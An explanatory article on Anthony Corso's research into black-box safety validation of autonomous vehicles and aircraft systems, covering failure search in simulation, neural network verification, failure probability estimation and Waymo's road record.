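# Anthony Corso on finding failures in AI systems and validating them

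## Anthony Corso's work and the three tasks of safety validation

Anthony Corso is an aerospace engineer who works on safety validation, which means testing an automated system, such as a driverless car or an aircraft controller, to find out how it fails and how often. Most of this testing happens in simulation. Road tests put people at risk and tend to come only at the end of a design project. Corso's central idea is that engineers should use a search program to find failures in simulation, because hand-picked test scenarios can miss failures that nobody thought of.

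Corso wrote his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), in Stanford University's department of aeronautics and astronautics, where Mykel Kochenderfer supervised him. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher until 2024 and was executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety from 2021 to 2024. Kiana Jafari now holds that post, according to the center's *Our People* page. Corso went on to co-found Terra AI, which applies machine learning to mineral exploration and other underground resources. In June 2026, the venture firm Khosla Ventures led a $20 million investment in the company (Axios, 2026), and Raising.fi's *Terra AI Raises $20 Million in Series A Funding* still named him as chief technology officer. Stanford lists him as a visiting scholar in his old department. So AI safety is no longer his main job, and most of his research on it dates from 2024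 or earlier.

He wrote much of that research with other people. The fullest statement of the approach is *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), which Corso wrote with Robert Moss, Mark Koren and Kochenderfer at Stanford and Ritchie Lee at NASA. (A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls something physical, such as a car.) The MIT Press textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), by Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and a fourth author, covers both testing by sampling and mathematical proof. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog covers the same material as the survey in plainer language. Corso very probably wrote it, since the writer thanks the survey's four other authors for their comments but not him, though the post uses "we" throughout.

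Corso speaks alone, without coauthors, in his thesis, the outline of a one-week course, and an interview. He taught the course, *Robust and Reliable Autonomous Systems*, in 2023 for the Stanford Center for Professional Development. The interview, with the reporter Andrew Myers, is *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Myers quotes Corso directly in some places and paraphrases him in others.

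The search method most closely tied to Corso's name is adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to look for likely failures. In an interview with the Library of Congress (2025), the Stanford researcher Duncan Eddy credited Lee with starting it. Corso and Harrison Delecki, then graduate students in the same laboratory, developed it further.

### The set-up

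A simulator contains the system under test, such as the software that drives a car, and an environment, which includes the road, the weather and other road users. At each time step, the system acts on sensor readings and the environment moves to a new state. An adversary, in practice a search program, applies disturbances. The Stanford AI Lab post gives sensor noise, the behavior of other road users and the weather as examples. The sequence of disturbances over a whole run, one per time step, is called a disturbance trajectory, X = [x1, x2, …, xN].

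Corso and colleagues hold the system and the environment fixed, so the disturbance trajectory X alone determines what happens. They write this as s = f(X), where f is the simulator and s is the sequence of states that the run passes through. All the randomness is in X, so running the simulator again with the same X produces the same crash or the same uneventful drive.

This is black-box testing because the tester runs f and looks at the result without having to know how the system works inside. The method is the same whether the system is a trade secret or a neural network too large for anyone to reason about step by step. Some versions let the adversary see the state of the environment, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars, and others don't.

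The tester also has to define failure. Corso and colleagues use a safety property, written ψ (psi), which is a rule that some bad event never happens. In one of their examples, two planes must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. They state such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for claims about measurements over time. English would be more flexible, but a formula is less ambiguous, and a computer can check it against a recorded run.

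The survey contrasts safety properties with liveness properties, which require that some good event eventually happens. A single recorded near-collision refutes the aircraft rule, but no finite recording can refute "the car will get there eventually", because the car might still arrive after the recording stops. If the property has a deadline, as in the survey's example of coming within 10 feet of the goal at some point in the next 100 seconds, one bad run is enough to refute it.

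Rules like these usually concern both the system and its surroundings. For example, nobody can check whether a car obeys the rule "The test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians" by examining the car alone. Partly for this reason, the group prefers the word "validation" to "verification". In the usage they follow, verification means proving that a system meets its requirements, while validation means making sure that it does its intended job in the place where it will operate. They are interested in validating whole prototypes in a simulation of that place.

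The last component is the disturbance model, p(X), a probability distribution that describes how likely each disturbance trajectory X is in real use. Engineers build it from expert judgment or fit it to data. The adversary can still choose any X, however improbable under this model.

### The three tasks

F is the set of failing trajectories, meaning every X for which the run f(X) breaks the rule ψ. Corso and colleagues define three things a tester might want to know about F.

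Falsification is the search for any failure whatever:

find any X in F

Most-likely failure analysis is the search for the failure with the highest probability under the disturbance model:

X* = arg max p(X), over all X in F

Failure probability estimation puts a number on how often the system fails when disturbances follow the model:

P(fail) = Σ p(X), over all X in F

When disturbances vary continuously, as a pedestrian's walking speed does, p(X) is a probability density and the sum becomes an integral. The survey expresses the same quantity as an expectation. If trajectories are drawn at random from p(X) and each is scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, P(fail) is the long-run average score.

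An invented example shows how the answers differ. A car approaches a pedestrian, and its sensor has three chances to see them. The sensor misses with probability 0.2 at step 1 and 0.1 at each of steps 2 and 3, independently. Two misses in a row cause a crash. There are eight possible disturbance trajectories.

| Sequence | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| see, see, see | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.648 | safe |
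| miss, see, see | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.162 | safe |
| see, miss, see | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.072 | safe |
| see, see, miss | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.072 | safe |
| miss, see, miss | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.018 | safe |
| miss, miss, see | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.018 | crash |
| see, miss, miss | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.008 | crash |
| miss, miss, miss | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.002 | crash |

A falsification algorithm succeeds if it returns any of the last three rows. It may well return three misses in a row, which happens once in 500 approaches. Most-likely failure analysis has to return miss, miss, see, which has a probability of 0.018. The failure probability is 0.018 + 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.028, or about one approach in 36.

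An engineer would do different things with these answers. Halving the miss rate at step 2 lowers the failure probability from 0.028 to 0.014, even though that sensor reading was already fairly good, because every crash in the table includes a miss there. Halving the miss rate at step 1 lowers it only to 0.019. An engineer who knew only the most likely failure, which involves the first two steps and accounts for nearly two thirds of the total risk, would probably choose to fix the unreliable first reading. Comparing the two fixes requires all of F, with its probabilities.

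The table also shows why the adversary has to search over sequences. Miss, see, miss and miss, miss, see contain the same number of errors and are equally probable, but the car stops in time only in the first. With three steps there are only eight sequences to check. A 30-second drive with ten sensor readings a second has 300 steps, and even if each reading can only be a hit or a miss, there are 2 to the power 300 sequences, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. The test problems in Corso's thesis are small by industrial standards but far too large to list in a table. In one, a rule-based driving program meets a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and in another it meets several other vehicles at a T-intersection.

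Other researchers have adopted this division of the problem. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a November paper about ships, uses the same three tasks and credits Corso's group for the set-up.

### Why any failure is too easy to find in a city

Myers reports that Corso compares validation to a video game played in reverse. The testing algorithm is the player, and it wins when the car crashes. But "our hope is that we don't find failure," Corso told Stanford HAI, since a long search that finds none gives some reason for confidence.

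Myers writes that falsification is the right approach for very risk-averse industries such as aviation. Any failure matters there, so the tester looks for any failure. Myers calls this both the highest tier of testing and a deliberately low bar. The bar is low for the tester, because even the most far-fetched crash counts as a failure, and that makes the test very hard for the system to pass.

The same test stops being useful for a driverless car in city traffic, where, Corso says, "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash." Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van one meter in front of the bumper. No brakes could stop the car in time, and an adversary that can place pedestrians anywhere will find this case quickly, whether the car drives carefully or recklessly. If F is never empty, finding a failure in it does not show which car is safer.

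The next task is harder, Corso says, because the search has to find likely failures, which are the ones a design team would most want to fix. The task after that is to estimate how probable failure is. Corso sees the tasks as building on one another, and the survey sorts them by use in much the same way, with falsification for discovering unknown failure modes and probability estimates for acceptance and certification.

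The argument about cities seems right, but the contrast with aviation is probably too neat. It comes from Myers's paraphrase, which may simplify what Corso said. Aircraft also need certification, so if probability estimates matter for certification, they matter for aircraft. An aircraft collision avoidance system also has to deal with other pilots, who can in principle maneuver into danger faster than any software can avoid it. Lee and colleagues tried adaptive stress testing on such a system in 2015, so the search for likely failures has roots in aviation too. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, nobody can guarantee the safety of a complex autonomous system in every situation, and the practical question is whether it is acceptably safe. The post makes no exception for aircraft. The difference is perhaps that controlled airspace rules out a lot of strange behavior that a busy street allows.

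Another way to deal with pathological crashes is to restrict the adversary. The survey describes work by Qin and colleagues (2019), who penalized disturbances that broke a set of rules, so that the simulated drivers around the test car would obey traffic law. This makes falsification informative again, because a crash among law-abiding drivers is harder to blame on the other drivers. The drawback is that real drivers break the law, and a car has to cope with them.

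Searching for likely failures avoids that drawback but makes the answer depend on the disturbance model. The invented example assumed that the sensor's misses were independent. In practice they often would not be, since a pedestrian who is hard to see at step 1 because of dark clothes is still in dark clothes at step 2. The survey's notation allows for this by letting the probability of a disturbance depend on the current state. Suppose that after any miss the chance of another miss at the next step is 0.5, with everything else as before. The three crash sequences now have probabilities of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.05, and the failure probability rises fivefold, from 0.028 to 0.14. The sequence miss, miss, see is now tied with three misses in a row as the most likely failure. A falsification algorithm does not use p(X), so it would return the same crashes under either model.

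## Why test learned systems in simulation when proofs of safety do not scale

Corso's case for searching in simulation is mostly a case against the alternatives. It is spread over his papers, his teaching and his interview with Stanford HAI. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. High accuracy on held-out data (examples kept back from training) does not show that a learned system is reliable.
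2. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement for every input in a defined set, does not scale to the networks in use.
3. Road tests come late and put people at risk.

So engineers have to search systems with learned parts for failures in simulation.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the other methods fall short. Whether simulation does better depends on the simulator, which none of the premises is about. Some of the premises have also held up better than others since Corso and his colleagues wrote about them.

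### Accuracy and the "big iid lie"

Corso opened his 2023 course for the Stanford Center for Professional Development with a topic he called "The big iid lie in ML", where "iid" stands for "independent and identically distributed". Under this assumption, every example in training, testing and later use is a separate draw from the same distribution. This is nearly true of a test set by construction. If a team shuffles 100,000 photographs and holds back 10,000 for testing, those 10,000 will look like the rest. The lie is presumably to assume that this stays true after deployment, when the system is used in new places, with new equipment and in later years. Such a change in the data is usually called distribution shift.

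Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much of a system's reliability its accuracy fails to capture. They evaluated 521 image classifiers, 234 published by other researchers and 287 they had trained themselves. Each of the three tasks included a real difference between the training and test images. In iWildCam, the classifier identifies animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras not in the training set. In FMoW, it identifies land use from satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onward. In Camelyon17, it looks for breast cancer in images of lymph node tissue, and the test images come from a different hospital.

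The group gave every model five scores from 0 to 1.

| Property | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | Share of correct labels on held-out images from the training distribution |
| Distribution-shift robustness | Accuracy on shifted images divided by in-distribution accuracy, averaged over three shifts |
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy on images with tiny, deliberately harmful changes, divided by in-distribution accuracy |
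| Calibration | How closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
| Out-of-distribution detection | How well the model's outputs separate relevant images from irrelevant ones, such as random noise |

The five properties were largely independent. For most pairs, R² was below 0.2, so one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. The main exception was that models that held up well under distribution shift also tended to be well calibrated, on all three datasets. More accurate models also had a weak tendency to be easier to attack.

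Some of this independence comes from how robustness is defined. On iWildCam and FMoW, models that were more accurate on ordinary test images were also more accurate on shifted ones, and the relationship was nearly linear. The robustness score divides shifted accuracy by ordinary accuracy, which removes much of that trend. A model that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, while one that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, although the first is more accurate on both kinds of image. Test accuracy can therefore help a buyer choose between two models, but it is a poor guide to how far the chosen model's accuracy will drop. On Camelyon17, test accuracy was only loosely related to which models did better on shifted images.

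Several techniques raised the average of the five scores, which the group calls the holistic reliability score. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, raised it by about 0.12 over the best baseline. Fine-tuning a large model pretrained on other images added about 0.08, as did training on altered copies of the existing images. Extra unlabeled images also helped, but by amounts that varied a lot between datasets. Training on attacked images was the only technique that reliably improved adversarial robustness, and it lowered accuracy somewhat on iWildCam. Methods designed specifically for distribution shift didn't consistently improve robustness to it.

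Averaging the scores can hide a serious weakness. A model with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 averages 0.74, and so does a model with 0.74 on everything. If the 0.1 is for adversarial robustness, the first model is right 90% of the time on ordinary images and 9% of the time under attack. That might not matter for counting deer, but it would for reading road signs. Corso and colleagues call the score "not comprehensive" and allow for different weights in different applications, but in any weighted average a strong score can still offset a dangerously low one. A minimum for each property would avoid this, but the group set none because acceptable levels depend on the use.

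The first premise therefore holds up well, at least for image classifiers of that period. Measuring all five properties still can't replace the simulator, because those are scored on single images, and the group points out that safety is a property of the complete system in its setting. In the pedestrian example above, one missed detection was harmless and two in a row caused a crash, and scores for single images can't distinguish those cases.

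### What a proof has to cover

The Stanford AI Lab post grants that white-box methods, which use knowledge of a system's design, can give a high degree of confidence and are often easy to interpret. Its complaint is that they work for small neural networks and not for the large ones in practical use. To see why, it helps to look at what a verifier has to do. Given a network n, a set of inputs U and a set of bad outputs B, it tries to prove that

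for every u in U, n(u) is not in B

U usually contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier can't try them one at a time and has to reason about whole regions.

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to reason about. But k units have up to 2^k on-off patterns. The networks in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system that is a standard test case, have 300 units each and so up to 2^300 patterns, as many as there were sensor sequences in the 30-second drive.

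Good verifiers skip most of them. They calculate limits on each layer's output, and if the limits on the last layer exclude B, the proof is finished. If not, they split the problem into cases and calculate tighter limits for each. This is often fast, but in the worst case each additional unit still doubles the number of cases.

A controller adds another difficulty, because each of its outputs changes the next input. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a small taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. The standard method divides the input space into cells and calculates which cells the aircraft could reach next from each one. With two inputs, the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading error, 128 slices per input make 16,384 cells. The camera image, even shrunk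 to 8 by 16 pixels, has 128 inputs, so the number of cells would have 270 digits. More fundamentally, nobody can write down which grids of pixels look like a runway.

So the group replaced the camera with a small image generator, trained on 10,000 flight simulator pictures of a 200-meter stretch of one runway. The generator produces a picture from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as where the dashes of the centerline fall. Joining the generator to the controller gave a single network with four inputs, small enough for existing tools to analyze. For each of the 16,384 cells, the group calculated the smallest and largest steering commands the controller could give, then used them to find which cells the aircraft might enter next.

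They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as the aircraft isn't pointing too far off course. If the initial heading error is less than 10 degrees, the controller also brings the aircraft close to the centerline within 16 seconds and keeps it there. Where the method couldn't prove safety, the result was inconclusive and didn't show that the controller fails.

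The guarantee covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked how closely the generator could match each of its training pictures, and the match was usually close. That check doesn't cover pictures unlike the training set, and the group left other weather, other times of day and random image noise to future work. The proof therefore relies on the iid assumption again, this time applied to the generator. The training pictures came from a flight simulator, so even this proof depends on a simulator being accurate.

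### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The claim that proofs don't scale is several years old, and verification tools have improved a good deal since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the annual competition for these tools. For 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, the winning tool either proved the property or found an input that breaks it. The runner-up was a verifier built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

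| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools must prove | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is acceptable across a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | Output stays close to a simpler model | 60 of 60 |
| Road-image generator with distance checker | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Generated car appears at about the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
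| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Label survives tiny changes to one photograph | 160 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Nine tools settled every question posed about the taxiing network, which comes from Katz and colleagues.

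Tools can now handle a network with tens of millions of parameters if it has five inputs, so size alone is no longer the obstacle. They still can't prove broad claims about networks with many inputs. For the small controllers, a proof can cover a whole region of situations. For an image classifier, it typically covers one photograph with very small changes to each pixel, and the next photograph needs a new proof. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel. (The team behind the winning tool also proposed the CIFAR-100 problems and had removed the easiest ones, so 80% understates what the tools can do there.)

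Transformers, the design behind language models, are even harder to verify. The competition's two image transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because their designers cut the number of layers so that the tools might be able to handle them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the next word fragment from GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers representing one input shift slightly. The method certified 40% of the samples at one size of shift, but these results are not strict proofs because it relied on a safety margin chosen by experiment.

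Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They would like future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

The second premise, that proofs do not scale, is therefore too broad. Nobody can prove that a car which reads camera images will avoid collisions in every street scene, and nothing in the competition suggests that anyone is close. But for a small controller with a handful of inputs, scale is no longer a good reason to go without a proof.

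### Road tests and Waymo's record

Stanford HAI wrote in 2022 that road tests, for all their drawbacks, are the ultimate arbiter of safety. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had counted more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse.

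If those figures are right, they weaken the premise's claim about risk. People were going to travel those miles anyway, and fewer of them got hurt than if humans had been driving. So road driving by a mature system can provide evidence without being reckless. The comparison doesn't excuse putting an untested prototype on the road, which is what Corso was worried about.

The claim that failures are found late has held up better. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. On November 11 the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and fixes, but the cars kept entering construction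 zones afterward. A good average over 270 million miles did not rule out repeated failure in one uncommon situation, and this failure was discovered when the cars were already in service.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, described another difficulty to Sataua. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Simulation has an advantage here because engineers can rerun every old scenario on each new version.

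Road tests also can't accumulate enough hours to measure how often very rare failures occur. According to the 2023 reliability paper, aviation can require failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 270 million miles take about 13.5 million hours, just over 1% of a billion. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 114 years to reach a billion hours. This shortage of hours seems a stronger reason for simulation than the danger of road tests, because it applies even when the tests hurt no one.

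### Two objections

Testing in simulation doesn't help if the simulator is wrong. It may produce crashes that could never happen, which wastes engineers' time, though they usually notice the error when they investigate. It may also leave out something that causes real crashes, and then the search finds nothing and nobody knows why. For example, a search can't discover that a car mishandles construction closures if the simulated freeway has none.

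Corso's colleagues at Stanford teach a partial answer in their course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*. The course begins with fitting the simulator's models to data and checking them, and only then moves on to searching for failures. Defenders of simulation can add that a proof about a controller also needs a model of the world, as the taxiing example showed, so switching to proofs doesn't avoid the problem. Both replies are fair, but the problem remains because engineers can only check a simulator against data they have, and data from last year's roads may not resemble next year's. The first premise therefore applies to the simulator as well as the car. Road driving is still the only one of these methods that can reveal something nobody thought to model.

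The other objection is that black-box testing ignores useful knowledge. A search that uses only inputs and outputs may take a long time to find a weakness that the engineers who built the system could have pointed out. The Stanford AI Lab post's practical reply is that a regulator or another outside body can run a black-box test without the company's designs. That is a good reason for outsiders to use black-box methods, but not for the company to ignore what its engineers know.

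Corso appears to accept much of this. He told Stanford HAI that the most exciting direction was "compositional validation", in which engineers test components such as the vision system separately and use what they learn about each one's failures to judge the whole system. This approach requires knowing what the components are. He also said the methods of the time, which tested the whole system at once, were not enough for a formal stamp of approval.

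### Proofs alongside searches

Corso has worked on proofs himself and doesn't reject them. In March 2022, the same month as the HAI interview, he and Sydney Katz gave an online talk, listed as the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar* (2022). They argued that regulators should require a wide variety of verification and validation techniques before certifying a system. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* is similarly broad, covering explainability and runtime monitoring (watching a system for trouble while it operates) as well as sampling and proofs, according to Penguin Random House.

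Several tools in the 2026 competition first search for an input that breaks the property, which takes little compute, and attempt a proof only if the search fails. Of the 3,164 problems the winner settled, it found failures in 1,182 and proofs for the other 1,982.

Work on the camera-based taxiing system, the talk's example, shows why one method is not enough. Kyle Julian, Ritchie Lee and Mykel Kochenderfer, who introduced the controller in 2020, used adaptive stress testing to search for failures. According to Katz and colleagues, they found sequences of image noise that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway. The later proof that the aircraft stays on the runway covers only the generator's images, without added noise, so the two results are compatible. A regulator who had seen only the proof would have had no reason to ask about noise.

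## How failures are searched for, and what a search that finds none shows

Trying disturbance trajectories at random until one causes a crash takes too long when a system seldom fails, so a search program needs some way to direct its search toward failures. The survey by Corso and colleagues sorts the methods into four families, which differ mainly in how much information they need from the simulator and whether they can estimate the probability of failure.

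### Four families of search

Optimization methods score each complete trajectory X with a cost function c(X) and look for the one with the lowest cost. A common choice is miss distance, the closest that two cars or two aircraft came to each other. For a rule in signal temporal logic, engineers can use its robustness, which is negative if the trajectory broke the rule, small and positive if it nearly did, and large and positive if it never came close. To favor likely failures, they subtract a multiple of p(X) from the cost. Standard optimizers, such as simulated annealing and genetic algorithms, then propose new trajectories.

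These methods need only one number per run from the simulator, which suits a company that wants to keep everything else private. But they search over whole trajectories, and the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. They can also get stuck on a near miss that every small change makes safer, even when a very different trajectory would cause a crash.

Path planning builds runs step by step. The best-known method, the rapidly-exploring random tree, grows a tree of situations that the simulator can reach. The program picks a random target situation, finds the nearest one already in the tree, and from there tries disturbances that move the simulation toward the target. The situation it reaches becomes a new branch. Runs can share their early steps, and the spread of the tree shows which situations remain untested. But the program needs to see the state of the environment,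 and the simulator must be able to replay a run exactly or start from a chosen state. The method works poorly when disturbances can reach only a small part of the state space, and long runs may need very large trees.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a function that chooses the next disturbance from the current state. In adaptive stress testing, the reward is:

log p(x | s) for each disturbance x applied in state s

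0 on reaching a failure

−λ if the run ends without one

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the first term sums to log p(X) over a whole run. In the pedestrian example, the sequence miss, miss, see scores ln 0.018, or about −4.0, and three misses score −6.2. The harmless run with no misses scores −0.4 − λ. With λ = 10, the most likely crash scores highest of all eight sequences. With λ = 3, the harmless run would score highest, and the program would learn not to disturb the car.

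A policy doesn't have to represent whole trajectories, so this approach works better for long runs. Some versions don't need access to the simulator's state. For example, when Lee and colleagues tested an aircraft collision avoidance system in 2015, they controlled the simulator only through the seed of its random number generator. However, training can take a great many runs and is sometimes brittle.

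Importance sampling is the family for estimating failure probabilities. The program draws trajectories from a different distribution, q(X), under which failures are more common, and then corrects for having done so:

P(fail) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(Xi)/q(Xi), over those of the N runs that fail

Suppose the program makes the pedestrian sensor miss half the time at every step. Each of the eight sequences now has a probability of 1/8, so three runs in eight crash instead of one in 36. The three crashes get weights of 0.144, 0.064 and 0.016 (the first is 0.018 divided by 0.125). These add up to 0.224, and the average over all eight sequences is 0.224/8 = 0.028, the right answer. The program needs about a twelfth as many runs as plain random sampling to reach the same precision.

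A poorly chosen q can make the estimate wrong. If q never produces the sequence see, miss, miss, the estimate settles at 0.020, and nothing in the results shows that a crash is missing. If q produces it very rarely, a few runs with very large weights dominate the average. The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to p(X), but constructing it requires knowing P(fail) first.

Practical methods search for failures in stages. The cross-entropy method starts with a sampling distribution q near p(X), refits q to the runs that came closest to failure, and repeats. Multilevel splitting breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. If a tenth of runs come within 20 meters of a collision, a tenth of those come within 10 meters, and so on for six levels down to a crash, the probability of a crash is one in a million.

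### Two driving experiments from 2020

In his thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso writes that existing methods are hard to interpret, scale poorly and are inefficient. He tried other approaches in two experiments from 2020.

A crash found in simulation is recorded as a long list of numbers, and an engineer can't easily tell which of them mattered. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) therefore searched for descriptions of failures, written as formulas in signal temporal logic. Their program scored each formula by drawing trajectories from p(X) that satisfied it, then checking whether they ended in a crash and how probable they were. It ran for 30 generations of 1,000 formulas each, keeping formulas that scored well, changing some at random and combining parts of others.

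The system under test was a rule-based driving program. In one scenario, it turned left across the path of another car. At each time step, that car had seven options: speed up moderately or hard, slow down moderately or hard, toggle its turn signal, switch between turning and going straight, or do none of these. It took the last option 97.6% of the time. The baseline, importance sampling, chose among the seven with equal probability. In the other scenario, a pedestrian stepped onto a crosswalk, and the baseline doubled the spread of the pedestrian's accelerations and of the sensor errors.

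| Scenario | Description the program found | Crash rate with description | Crash rate with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, other car at 10 m/s | Other car accelerates hard at the start | 97% | 0.8% |
| Left turn, other car at 29 m/s | Other car toggles its signal or brakes hard at the start | 16% | 0.2% |
| Crosswalk, small sensor errors | Pedestrian keeps an almost constant velocity | 100% | 13% |
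| Crosswalk, large sensor errors | Pedestrian accelerates slightly and the sensor misjudges their speed | 100% | 8% |

When the other car was moving at 20 m/s, toggling its turn signal once at the start caused a crash 99% of the time. An engineer can use that result directly, because it shows that the driving program relies too much on turn signals. The crosswalk formulas are less helpful. One specifies an acceleration of 0.019 m/s² in one direction and −0.026 in the other, which is readable but doesn't explain much.

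The crashes were also more plausible than the baseline's, since a formula fixes only a few disturbances and the rest are sampled from p(X). But the comparison of crash rates overstates the method's advantage, because it doesn't count the tens of thousands of runs used to find the formulas.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, wanted a program that produces many different failures in realistic proportions. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. It is 1 in a crash and 0 after a safe finish. Anywhere else it is the average of v over the possible next states, weighted by the probabilities of the disturbances that lead there. Dynamic programming calculates these values by working backward from the end. The program then chooses disturbance x with probability

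p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that x leads to. In the pedestrian example, v is 0.028 at the start, 0.1 after a miss at step 1 and 0.01 after a clear view. So the program should make the sensor miss at step 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.028, or 0.71, and should always make it miss at step 2. Every run then ends in a crash, and the three crashes occur in the same proportions as in real use.

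The difficulty is the number of states. Each car had 900 possible states on the group's grid, which makes 810,000 combinations for two cars and about 590 trillion for five. For the five-car scene, the group paired the test car with each of the other four and solved each pair separately. A neural network then combined the four solutions, weighting each according to the situation, and added its own estimate to correct for interactions among several cars. The group trained the network on runs of the full scene.

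| Method | Crash rate, two cars | Crash rate, five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs from p(X) | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| Importance sampling with equal probabilities | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Dynamic programming (with recombination for five cars) | 16.7% | 22.2% |

The group reports gains of one to two orders of magnitude over importance sampling. The gain is that large over the cross-entropy method, but over equal-probability sampling it is only about threefold with two cars and sevenfold with five. However, equal-probability sampling found crashes that were much less likely to occur, because it filled every run with rare disturbances.

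In one of the five-car crashes, the driving program again failed when another car signaled a turn and then went straight. To keep the problem manageable, the group let only one of the other four cars deviate at each time step, which cut the combinations of disturbances from 2,401 to 28. The search therefore couldn't find crashes in which two drivers make a mistake at the same moment.

### Diffusion models and safer perception

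*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024), which Corso co-wrote, trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to turn random noise into a disturbance trajectory with a requested robustness. Each round of training concentrates on runs closer to failure. The researchers tested the model on five problems, the largest with 1,200 disturbance values per run. One was a simulated lunar lander that misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million attempts. There, 67% of the model's trajectories caused a failure, and 88% of a sample of 1,000 true failures were close to one of them. Adaptive stress testing caused a failure 91% of the time, but its trajectories were close to only 3% of the sample because it kept producing much the same failure. Collecting the true failures took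 two billion random runs, or 520 days on one processor core, while the diffusion model needed 100,000 runs. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the idea to a four-way intersection, but still with only one other car.

Knowing which errors are dangerous can also help engineers build a better system. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), Corso, Katz and colleagues studied a camera system that detects other aircraft. They calculated how much risk a missed detection adds in each situation. It adds little when a collision is already unavoidable, and most when there is just enough time to get out of the way. They included this risk in the quantity that training minimizes, and used more training images of the situations where a miss is most dangerous. They then simulated 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision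 if nobody maneuvered. The two changes together cut the number of near collisions by 37% compared with ordinary training, and the choice of images alone cut it by 33%. They offer no safety guarantee and say that such a system still needs separate validation.

### When the search finds nothing

Corso told Stanford HAI that confidence grows the longer a search runs without finding a failure. How sure anyone can be after such a search is one of the problems that the Stanford AI Lab post lists as needing more research.

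When plain random testing finds no failures, a tester can calculate an exact upper confidence bound on the failure probability. Suppose the tester makes n independent runs with disturbances drawn from p(X), and none fails. If the true failure probability is P, the chance of this is (1 − P)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for P gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that P is below 3/n. A bound of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. The survey gives a looser formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 1.8 trillion runs for the same bound.

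Three million runs may well be feasible. Delecki and colleagues ran a simple intersection scenario six million times in about four days of computing on a single core. A detailed simulator that needs 30 seconds per run would complete three million runs in about a day on 1,000 machines.

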